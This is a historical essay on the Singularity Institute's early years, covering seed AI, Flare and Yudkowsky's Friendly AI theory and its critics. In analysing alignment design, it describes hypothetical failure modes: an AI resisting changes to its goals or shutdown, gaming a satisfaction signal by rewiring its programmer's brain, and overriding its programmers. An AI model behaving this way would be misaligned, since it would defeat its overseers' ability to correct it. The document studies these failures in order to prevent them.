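# The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, 2000 to 2004

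## The founding and the plan to build a self-improving AI, 1999 to 2001

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small nonprofit organisation in the Atlanta area of Georgia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 to build an artificial intelligence that would keep improving its own design until it surpassed humans. Within four years the institute held that nobody should start such a project until the theory of safe goals was advanced enough. It moved to California in 2005 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

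The "Singularity" in the name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He used the word for the point at which extrapolation breaks down because minds greater than human have begun to shape events. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. SIAI used the word more narrowly, for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. It relied on a mechanism that the British statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

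In the 1990s, much of the discussion of these ideas took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) admired the list's cleverness but relayed complaints that it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His remedy was a separate Singularitarian list, open only to people he approved, where enthusiasts without money might meet "Internet tycoons". He said he would relax the entry standard for almost any interested millionaire. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was the sort of ally he had in mind. According to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the institute, the two men met on the Extropians list after both had participated in it for several years.

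### The seed AI argument

Yudkowsky's name for the machine he wanted to build was a "seed AI". The argument for it runs as follows.

1. Programmers write an AI that is less intelligent than a person but can understand and alter its own source code.
2. The AI finds changes that make it more intelligent, and so better at programming.
3. The improved AI goes over its design again and finds changes that its earlier version could not have found.
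4. The cycle, known as recursive self-improvement, repeats until the AI passes human level and no longer needs its programmers.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI less intelligent than its programmers could still improve on their work, because source code would be its natural environment. Humans have no "codic cortex" that handles code as the visual cortex handles images, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture pixel by pixel. An AI with a built-in sense for code might program well while it was still poor at most other things. As a precedent he cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in fields from game-playing to chip design.

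The harder question is whether the cycle keeps going. Suppose, for illustration, that the first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability and each later round adds r times the previous gain, so the gains are 1, r, r² and so on. If r is 0.5, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) = 2 but never exceeds it. If r is 1.1, the total is about 16 after ten rounds and about 1,164 after fifty, and it grows without limit. If r is exactly 1, the AI gains one unit every round, so its ability grows steadily rather than explosively.

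The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence makes possible another at least as large, and that this continues well past human level. A better programmer finds more improvements, which raises r, but r falls as the easy improvements are used up. The four steps don't establish which effect is stronger.

Yudkowsky had also given a version based on speed alone in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. These intervals add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. No physical hardware could achieve that, so the calculation is better read as a claim about how sharply progress might accelerate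 before it met a limit.

In 1998 two other transhumanists, the philosopher Max More and the economist Robin Hanson, disputed the jump from human-level to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) and urged sceptics to look at the details of a particular seed AI instead of arguing about AI in general. This was a reasonable reply, since r depends on the design, but its strength then depended on a design that nobody had built.

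*Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky first published in 1998 and rewrote in 2000, described the design. Its imagined AI, Elisson, would consist of "domdules", or domain modules. Each domdule would let the AI represent the elements of one subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a purpose, and invent something that achieves a goal. The domdule for source code would be called the codic cortex. Elisson would be a seed AI because it could also change itself, learn new subjects unaided, fit new ways of representing things into the rest of its mind, and adjust when its own architecture changed.

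### The Plan and the Principles

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, who was 20, published two documents that turned this design into a programme. *The Plan to Singularity* (version 1.0, 2000) starts from the finished seed AI and works backwards to something programmers could begin at once. His target for finishing the AI was 2010, and preferably 2005. He thought nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, probably through war, and he estimated that 2010 was the deadline for creating a superintelligence before that happened.

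He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build by the deadline, so he proposed to create an industry, much as the Web had grown around a few shared protocols. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI architecture called Aicore. The first release, Chrystalyn, would be a simplified Elisson that could not rewrite its own architecture. Companies would use it for dull but lucrative work such as finding bugs and cutting the cost of software. Their money and programmers would improve Aicore until a dedicated project could build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

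A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and to grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. In the long run he looked to Silicon Valley millionaires for most of the money. He thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China if governments tried to regulate AI, and he suggested keeping copies of its materials offshore.

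*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end", so believing it would happen was not enough. The Singularity also had to be for the whole human race, which excluded anyone who hoped to become a god and leave everyone else behind. Under "Nonsuppression", Yudkowsky opposed any attempt to ban rival technologies, including nanotechnology, arguing that a ban would hand them to rogue states and terrorists and that regulators would turn to AI next.

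Yudkowsky argued for speed under the principle of "Solidarity". Sooner or later, he reasoned, somebody will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence can at least have a conscience. Humanity's best chance was therefore to create the Singularity "as fast as possible". Even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he wrote, dying in the creation of something better might be less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. In the surviving text, a revision from April 2001, he recalled having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", in which case speed and safety would hardly conflict. By the time of the revision he was less certain that such ethics would mean kindness to humans.

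On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. He now thought the AI industry might be unnecessary, and the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. The long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, which a small private research team would design. The advice on setting up an institute was redundant because one now existed. He attributed most of the change to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which persuaded him that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. The argument was theoretical, with no experiment or prototype behind it. He kept the old strategy as a fallback, and he did not list the race against nanotechnology among the outdated points.

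### Incorporation and the first mission

The founders incorporated SIAI in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began and which relies here on the institute's "About" page. The 2005 Wikipedia article gives the date as 22 July and does not list Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as a founder, but the institute's own account is the better authority on both points. Yudkowsky took the title of Research Fellow, and Brian Atkins signed a 2001 email as Director. Less is recorded about Sabine Atkins's role. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of a later version of the Wikipedia article, describes both Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs.

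On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that the institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity, which made donations to it tax-deductible in the United States. It began to take donations by cheque and PayPal. He told readers of the Foresight Institute's website, which served people interested in nanotechnology, that the institute intended to use the money to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman mind.

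On its tax return for 2000, SIAI gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was its name for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. A common summary is that SIAI's founders set it up simply to speed up AI and only later discovered the danger. This fits the institute less well than it fits the Plan of January 2000, which it describes fairly well. In setting out his aims there, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as the threat and AI as the rescue.

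A return for 2000 would normally have been filed in 2001, so its wording is weak evidence of what the founders were thinking in July 2000. But in an email later in 2000, Yudkowsky mentioned exchanges with another researcher about Friendly AI, and a section on the subject that he had not yet published. The idea was therefore in use within months of the founding, well before the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, its first long work on safe goals, in June 2001. The founders certainly wanted to move quickly, and they seem to have thought they could develop AI both quickly and safely by building it themselves.

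### SL4

The institute found much of its audience on SL4, a mailing list whose first message was sent on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rate which future technologies a person can contemplate with "calm acceptance", in the words of the Foresight Institute's notice of the scale. Level 0 covers the technology of ordinary modern life, and Level 4 covers the Singularity and whatever lies beyond it. In an email of October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that people had begun to use the levels for whatever fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. As an example, he put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

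SL4 was a list for Level Four readers. In a 2002 invitation to its live chat, Yudkowsky explained that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. Not all members were his followers. In an April 2000 reply on the list, Greg A proposed his software company's "social automation" as a way to extend human control of the universe while restraining technological growth enough to protect what is human.

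Ben Goertzel, a more important participant, was building an AI system called Webmind and had read *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He expected a Friendly AI to gain intelligence slowly and keep working within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely, and hoped to persuade Goertzel to at least design for that case. This was the dispute about r again, between two people who both intended to build such an AI. It mattered for safety because designers who expect a slow rise can hope to correct their mistakes along the way.

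The institute also used the SL4 list to share news. Yudkowsky announced a draft of his paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* there in 2002, and in 2004 the institute posted its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, which thanked recent donors.

### Flare

Flare, a programming language, was the only piece of the original Plan that SIAI turned into a public software project. It had been the easiest and most conventional item in the Plan. Yudkowsky could hand it to somebody else, and the AI work would not need it until later. SIAI launched it on 23 July 2001. The institute's board chose a programmer, Dmitriy Myshkin, to lead the project and answer only to the board. In his acceptance message, which Yudkowsky forwarded the next day, Myshkin said he hoped Flare would speed up the institute's work on general intelligence and seed AI. Yudkowsky handled specifications and architecture, and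 the project's homepage also listed a senior architect, Mike Li, and two software engineers.

Flare was to be the first "annotative" language, meaning one in which a programmer can attach a note to anything in a program without disturbing what is already there. The Flare project's *Idioms of Flare* gives the example of a person stored as `<human><arms>2</arms><legs>2</legs></human>`. The notation is XML, a standard format that marks each piece of data with a named tag. Suppose a different programmer, working on a module called "society", wants to record the person's social status. In the Singularity Institute's overview of the language (2001) this takes one line:

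`person%.status = 19`

The percent sign puts the note on a separate "plane" that belongs to the society module. The note is hidden from the module that defined the person unless its code looks it up, so the two cannot collide. Python also lets a programmer add a property to an object, but the new property may overwrite an old one of the same name, and a plain number cannot carry a note. In Flare, both numbers and notes could carry notes. Some readers disliked the choice of XML. Yudkowsky replied that Flare needed the underlying tree of labelled, extensible elements, and that the angle brackets mattered only when a program saved its data or displayed its internals to a human.

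Flare was relevant to seed AI because it would store programs in the same form as data, so an AI could read and annotate its own code as easily as a list of names. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how a very limited AI might begin to improve itself. The AI would read the notes attached to a function to learn what the function does, change the code directly, and run the new version. Flare would raise an error if the change broke a declared rule, such as one forbidding the function from affecting anything outside itself. The AI would then score the result against a test stored as another note. Lisp, the traditional language of AI research, also keeps code and data in one form, but the meaning of an item in a Lisp list often depends on its position, so inserting an item can change the role of everything after it.

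*Goals of Flare* estimated that 90 to 97 per cent of self-improving AI was cognitive science and had little to do with programming languages. Flare would let the researchers start without first becoming specialists in compilers. If it was not ready in time, they would write imitation Flare in Python, according to the institute's overview of the project (2001).

Flare was open source, but the AI was not going to be. In an email of 12 July 2001, Yudkowsky said he had planned to open-source the AI too, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, the best-known writer on the method. He wrote that open source works best when the thing to be made is already well understood, as Linux was because similar systems already existed. He thought a project also needs running code that already does something interesting, or volunteers will not come. Open source also suits a scattered team, while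 he expected an AI in its early stages to need a very close one. He did not argue in the email that publishing the code of a self-improving AI might be dangerous.

Flare met these conditions only in part. Other languages offered models for many of its features, and volunteers could divide the work. But at the launch Flare had no running code and its specification was unfinished. The team hoped to write the first line of code in late August. A reader named Adrian Tymes had already objected that spring that the Plan credited Flare with solving problems although nobody could inspect a specification. Atkins answered that only documents on the institute's own site were sure to be current.

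The 2005 Wikipedia article says the institute quietly shelved Flare less than a year after the launch, while Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. They may both be right if work stopped in 2002 and the formal decision came later. According to the article, the institute dropped Flare because its analysts had concluded that inventing a language to tackle AI only reflected ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. *Goals of Flare* had already partly conceded this by placing nearly all of the difficulty outside the language. By 2005 the institute tentatively planned to write its AI in C++ or Java.

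## Creating Friendly AI and its critics, 2001 to 2003

SIAI published its full account of Friendly AI, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky tried to describe an AI that would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. He held that any AI advanced enough to make plans about the real world must benefit humans without harming them.

Yudkowsky used "volition-based Friendliness" as a working standard of good behaviour, meaning that the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people do not want, and should try to fulfil their requests. But he thought listing the right actions was a small part of the job. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the AI had to want to find out what Friendliness required and correct its own version of it.

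Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that works only while the AI is unintelligent or believes something false, because neither condition would last. He also thought it prudent to assume nobody could forcibly constrain the AI. He called such assumptions "conservative" in an engineer's sense. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For Friendly AI, the engineer's caution meant planning for an AI that reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours and has its own nanotechnology, so that it needs no human cooperation. It also meant assuming the programmers had made basic philosophical errors and would get no second chance.

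Yudkowsky's reason was the size of the stakes. A city's traffic-control AI could affect a few million lives and a superintelligence could affect billions, so a 0.1 per cent chance of the second deserves as much attention as the certainty of the first. He did not rely on the exact figures, and he expected AI's intelligence to rise very fast in any case.

### The case against anthropomorphism

Much of *Creating Friendly AI* argues that people fear the wrong things about AI because they imagine it as a person. A human who is punched in the nose wants to punch back, but Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it and that hitting back would change how people treated it later. The urge to retaliate is a complicated product of evolution, and he saw no reason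 for it to appear in source code unless somebody put it there.

An AI might still decide that retaliation was useful, but Yudkowsky argued that it would have little reason to turn the decision into an instinct. Human neurons fire about 200 times a second, which is too slow for people to reason through a fight, so they evolved an instinct to retaliate. A computer can repeat the reasoning almost instantly, and an instinct would also make it retaliate when doing so did harm.

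Yudkowsky made the same argument about selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds put themselves at the centre of their goals. An AI designed to care only about people would have no selfish nature to suppress. He therefore had little faith in layers of restraints designed to hold back a rebellious machine, writing, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost".

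This is a good argument against expecting resentment or a lust for power by default, but an AI can do great harm without either. Yudkowsky himself gave the example, in a footnote, of a traffic controller that values only the flow of traffic and might run over pedestrians to raise average speeds, because it had never considered that this was bad. He also discussed the sceptics' example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do it. Even if such an AI placed no value on itself, it could behave much like a selfish one. It would have reason to protect itself, since it cannot finish the work if somebody switches it off.

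In another footnote, Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature. He treated this as a minor exception, but it has become a larger one now that the leading models are trained on huge quantities of human writing.

### A goal system that expects its programmers to be wrong

Yudkowsky's design deals first with mistakes about means. In what he called a "cleanly" Friendly system, Friendliness is the only supergoal, meaning the only goal valued for its own sake. Everything else, even self-improvement, is a subgoal, valuable only insofar as the AI expects it to lead to Friendliness. In one of his examples, doing A is worth 14.81 points more than not doing it. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29 points, and it loses that value if the prediction turns out to be false. If the programmers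 say that fulfilling users' requests is Friendly, and the AI gives this 98 per cent confidence, it can still discover exceptions, such as requests from Saddam Hussein, without changing its supergoal.

If the AI has misjudged a particular action, or the programmers have taught it badly, they can correct it by telling it so. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what they typed as evidence, to be weighed by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that some action X is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, X is then Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. The AI expects the programmers to call X unFriendly in only 9 of the first group but in 9,000 of the second. Once they do call it unFriendly, 9,009 worlds remain possible, and X really is unFriendly in 9,000 of them:

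9,000 / (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%

A single sentence from the programmers overturns the AI's confidence because it believes they would hardly ever be wrong about such a thing, but they also taught it that belief. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular and replied that the AI could check the programmers' record. If one in five of the statements they marked as 99 per cent certain were false, it would learn to read "99%" as 80 per cent. A deliberate lie would do more damage, since the AI would then have to doubt everything else they had told it, including their assurances of honesty.

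The supergoal itself may also be wrong, and an AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to keep them as they are. If a programmer wants to delete one of its three supergoals, refusing serves the AI's present goals better, because its future self will then pursue all three instead of two. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the institute's short introduction to the subject, makes the same point with a factory AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. The AI resists a switch to red because its future self would paint fewer cars green.

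Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its supergoals as a possibly mistaken description of something outside itself. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Better information about the goal would raise that figure, so the AI has a motive to accept corrections. Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. If one signal, such as the programmer's satisfaction, always determined what the goal was, the AI would pursue that signal. In one of his imagined failures, the AI offers to rewire the programmer's brain so that he is satisfied with everything it does.

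Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to listen to its programmers only while it thinks they know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky accepted this because he wanted a mature AI to be able to overrule them when they were wrong. But the AI must then judge correctly whether it is mature.

"Shaper/anchor semantics" address programmers' bad moral reasoning. A shaper is a cause of someone's moral beliefs, such as the principle that people count equally. If a programmer bases a moral judgement on a sound principle and a factual mistake, the AI should keep the principle, correct the mistake and rework the conclusion. An anchor marks a judgement whose reasons the programmer cannot fully explain. The AI should look for the missing reasons instead of dropping the judgement as soon as one stated argument fails.

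The last mechanism, "causal validity semantics", covers errors in the design of the goal system, and even in the theory behind it. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" deletes the q because they didn't intend it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its own design the same way, working out what its makers had been trying to build and correcting whatever didn't match. If its makers later decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the AI should be able to agree with them and rewrite itself.

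This rested on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky saw a problem with the rule, since the chain of causes goes back to a time before life, when no causes were valid. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the AI with no goals, and so with no reason to apply the rule. He proposed that the AI use its philosophy as a whole to judge each part, as human philosophers do. He admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this point and called the conclusion very tentative.

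He also wanted the result not to depend on who wrote the program. The AI would base its morality on the mental traits that nearly all humans share, and discount its makers' personal beliefs. He argued that selfish desires would largely cancel out, because each person's desires favour somebody different, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. When an SL4 member named Anand asked what evidence there was for shared traits in moral thinking, Yudkowsky referred him to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. This supports the idea of shared mental machinery, but people who share it may still reach different moral conclusions. This objection was still unresolved when Yudkowsky returned to the problem in 2004 with Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

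### Aileen

In June 2002 Yudkowsky posted an imaginary conversation to SL4 to show the purpose of this work. It builds on a set of failures in *Creating Friendly AI* in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI starts turning the universe into copies of him. An AI with fixed goals continues despite his protests. A better design accepts his correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest, and the best design stops to ask him before going ahead.

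Two safeguards help produce that pause. An injunction is a rule the AI follows even when it seems pointless, as a careful traveller always leaves for the airport half an hour early. In a "wisdom tournament", the AI rehearses how it would have handled a problem if its goal system had been less complete. The Alignment Forum's summary of the document describes a further precaution, the "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to delay its rapid self-improvement while they catch up on Friendliness.

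In the conversation, the programmer tells the AI, Aileen, that horrified programmers are usually a sign of a badly built goal system. Aileen asks how to tell when the AI is simply wiser than they are. The programmer suggests asking whether they would still object if they became more intelligent. Selfish programmers horrified to learn that they will not be kings of the world would change their minds, but programmers horrified by an AI that wants to tile the universe with copies of them would not. Until Aileen is well beyond human intelligence, it should lean towards agreeing with its programmers. If it wrongly agrees with them, they can probably recover, but if it wrongly defies them, they may not be able to.

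Aileen then raises the most serious difficulty. The AIs in the examples went wrong because of the foundations of their reasoning, so if Aileen were in the same position, it would reason from its own foundations that it was right and override the advice. The programmer suggests that it give every statement some chance of being false. Aileen replies that this barely helps, because general doubt gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers.

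The programmer's second answer is that all of Aileen's reasoning about goals depends on what its makers intended. If they really are mistaken, Aileen will probably still be able to see this later, even if it cooperates now. Aileen accepts this and also concludes that if the programmers try to win its agreement by contradicting their earlier advice about recognising mistakes, they are probably the ones in the wrong.

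Yudkowsky used the example to argue tentatively that the design was "structurally inescapable", since the AI should be able to recognise any failure he could imagine as a programmer's mistake. But he wrote both sides of the conversation, and Aileen already understands the distinctions the design is supposed to teach. He conceded that anyone having such a conversation with a real AI would be in serious trouble, because an AI that intelligent should have learned these things long before. The example explains the aim well but gives no evidence that a program could be built to reason like Aileen.

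### The Sysop and the politics of AI

If the design worked, the first superintelligence might hold almost unlimited physical power. Yudkowsky thought it would probably use that power to create a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space. The Sysop would make killing, harming or altering people without their consent as impossible as breaking a law of physics. People could upload their minds into computers and each have a share of the Solar System, or stay on Earth.

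Yudkowsky thought that the alternative, many independent societies each run by its own superintelligence, would eventually lead one of them to attack the others or torture its inhabitants behind defences nobody could break. He insisted that the programmers should not write the Sysop into the AI, because it was a prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose, and the AI should drop the idea if the evidence contradicted it.

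In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to choose between risks. He compared a plan that carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction with one that offers a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all such risks but otherwise carries a 90 per cent risk. The second plan's total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 per cent, though it may sound more hopeful. He still wanted AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, which a trustworthy AI could help people to manage. He favoured "selective support" and marked both regulation and relinquishment, meaning giving up the technology, as harmful policies. He expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable".

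In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that corporations would build AIs to make profits and governments would build them to gain power. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by regulation and an agency to enforce it, could make them protect everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the real danger was that people would destroy the world by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that those who didn't were only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

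This answer was incomplete, because knowing how to build a fair AI does not make anyone want to build one. Yudkowsky offered little more than his belief that nobody capable of such work would use it for something "so small and mean". His argument about enforcement was stronger. Regulators would need some way to tell a safe design from an unsafe one, and he said he could not write rules that would keep a project safe if its researchers did not understand enough to write them themselves.

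Hibbard developed his case for regulation later that month, putting the chance of an unsafe outcome without it close to 1.0. He thought a ban on AI was technically impossible. Under his proposal, designers would have to prove to expert inspectors that their systems were safe. He expected outlaw projects to struggle because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He thought serious regulation could wait until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. He acknowledged that countries without such rules were "a disturbing problem". Yudkowsky answered that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that voters' backing would only make it more confident.

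Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who had debated the speed of self-improvement with Yudkowsky, traced the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hibbard to how quickly AI would arrive. In remarks that Hibbard quoted, he said that regulation and careful peer review could help if AI arrived gradually, while SIAI's analysis mattered more if one system suddenly shot ahead. He expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late in a sudden takeoff, so his political disagreement with Yudkowsky depended heavily on a forecast that neither could test.

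### What the theory left undefined

Hibbard's other criticisms were about the design. The SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, dated 14 June 2001, gave other AI projects recommendations based on *Creating Friendly AI*. They recommended building in some features early, because adding them to a more advanced AI might be much harder. Hibbard complained that the Guidelines relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, which left powerful organisations free to interpret them as they liked.

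Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it could perform. He added that the Guidelines could never have forced unwilling people to build a Friendly AI.

Adrian Tymes had made a more practical complaint on the Extropians list in April 2001. He urged Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for somebody else to build the system, arguing that a designer who keeps the plan in his head can easily fool himself that it is well organised. *Creating Friendly AI* met part of this demand when version 1.0 came out two months later, and Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But two years later Yudkowsky still did not have a complete specification.

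Hibbard also pointed out that only a superintelligence could separate what humans share from what is personal to each of them, as the document's full definition of Friendliness required, so the AI would need some other values while it was learning. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, should do what its programmer said. He agreed that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI.

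Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether Bayesian reasoning was a sufficient basis for intelligence. Hibbard said an AI must also learn from rewards and sensory experience, while Yudkowsky said both kinds of learning followed from Bayesian reasoning.

Hibbard proposed instead to reward AIs for human happiness, which they would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. An advantage was that the AI would have a measurable goal from the start, before it could understand an abstract word such as "Friendliness". But *Creating Friendly AI* had already described how such a goal could fail. An AI rewarded for signs of happiness might find it easier to alter people's brains or expressions than to improve their lives, just as the imagined AI had offered to rewire its programmer. Hibbard hoped that his AIs would keep human values at the centre of their thinking, but he did not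 explain how the reward would prevent this.

By then Yudkowsky's estimate of the problem's difficulty had changed. In May 2001, *What is Friendly AI?* had described making an AI Friendly as a small effort compared with creating one at all. In his May 2003 reply to Hibbard, he wrote that finding a model of Friendly AI that worked was "very hard".

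## A theory of intelligence, a shortage of money and a change of mind, 2002 to 2003

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* dealt with the intelligence that a self-improving AI would use to pursue the goals discussed in *Creating Friendly AI*. He circulated a draft in April 2002, and the paper came out in 2007 in a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin.

Yudkowsky thought AI research suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain intelligence. He believed that intelligence came from many specialised parts that depend on one another. He thought that removing many of these parts would stop the mind from working, rather than just make it less efficient, as removing the heart stops the whole body.

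Yudkowsky took this view, and the arithmetic behind it, from evolutionary psychology. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20 per cent of people, only 1 person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. A complicated organ can therefore work reliably only if nearly everyone has all the genes for it. He concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery all humans share and ignore the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

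Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high-level ability without the levels beneath it. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds two 32-bit numbers and so try to store every possible sum. Their table would need 2³² × 2³² entries, about 18 billion billion, while a real computer needs only a few rules for combining bits. He suspected that AI's "common sense" problem, the endless list of facts that programs seemed to need, often had the same cause. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and proved nothing about AI.

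### Five levels, and how an AI might learn "five"

Yudkowsky's theory divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one before:

1. **Code** is what the programmers write. Its human counterpart is the neurons.
2. **Sensory modalities** are senses, such as sight. They pick out what stays the same when the raw input changes, so that a tilted chess pawn still looks like the same pawn.
3. **Concepts** are categories learned from experience. A mind can use the concept "red" to recognise red things, and also to imagine a red lemon.
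4. **Thoughts** are temporary combinations of concepts, much like sentences, that create or change a particular mental image.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

As he put it, "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented."

One of his examples is an AI that learns the concept "five" in a simulated world of billiard balls. The code runs both the world and the AI's sense for it, which detects the balls and their movements. The AI might learn "red" by noticing that certain balls have similar colours, but it can't learn "five" this way because the programmers have given its sense no ability to count.

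It has to build the concept of five from simpler ones. By putting pegs into holes, it learns that one peg can't fill two holes, and that a matching is complete when nothing is left over. It can then remember one group of five balls and pair each ball with one in a new group. If neither group has a ball left over, the new group also has five.

At the level of thoughts, the AI applies the concept to something in front of it, as in "that group is a five". Deliberation uses such thoughts. In the test Yudkowsky sketched, the AI faces a series of "gates", each with four options, and passes each gate by choosing the group of five. It guesses the rule, moves a ball to press a button, and revises its guess if it fails. It must pass ten gates in a row, which would happen by luck about once in a million (4¹⁰) attempts.

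A programmer could write a ball counter far more easily, but it would not count groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer had planned for that. The AI also couldn't take the counter apart to make new ideas, as it can with the concept it has built for itself. For example, it gets "more than five" by requiring a ball to be left over in the new group, and "the same number as" by pairing two new groups with each other.

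The AI might also pass the test with the wrong concept. If it takes a fixed time to process each ball, it could learn to choose whatever takes about 20 milliseconds to process. Yudkowsky noted that psychologists had made a similar mistake when they thought infants were responding to the number of objects, when the infants were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. To avoid the problem, he proposed a more complicated task in which number was the simplest answer. The same difficulty would affect any attempt to teach an AI what "Friendly" means, although he did not make that connection here.

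### From a model of the world to seed AI

Yudkowsky also needed a way to judge whether an AI's ideas were about anything, since a programmer can label a piece of data "hamburger" even if the program contains no other information about hamburgers. He distinguished four increasingly strong "bindings" between a model and the thing it represents.

| Binding | What the AI can do | In the billiards world |
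|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Hold a model that corresponds to something real | Represent a ball and its position |
| Predictive | Forecast what will happen | Predict where the ball will roll |
| Decisive | Forecast the results of a few actions and choose the best | Pick one of the four options at a gate |
| Manipulative | Start from a desired result and invent actions that lead to it | Work out a series of moves that brings a distant ball to a button |

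The sensory binding is the easiest to fake, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind. The manipulative binding is the hardest, because the AI may have far too many possible actions to try one by one and so has to reason backwards from its goal.

An AI can have the same bindings to itself. Suppose it notices that one of its processes produces useful ideas when given more computing power, and gives that process more power whenever such ideas would help. It would then be using a model of itself to change how it thinks. A seed AI would also use such a model to change its own code.

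Yudkowsky was more careful about self-improvement here than he had been in *The Plan to Singularity*. He said researchers could not start with an unintelligent program and rely on it to improve itself into a mind. They would first have to build a general intelligence, and self-improvement would follow.

Yudkowsky also distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. Human culture is an example of the weak kind, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the learning have stayed much the same. A seed AI would be an example of the strong kind, because its improvements would also make it more intelligent. He therefore refused to use the growth of human culture to predict how fast a seed AI would progress.

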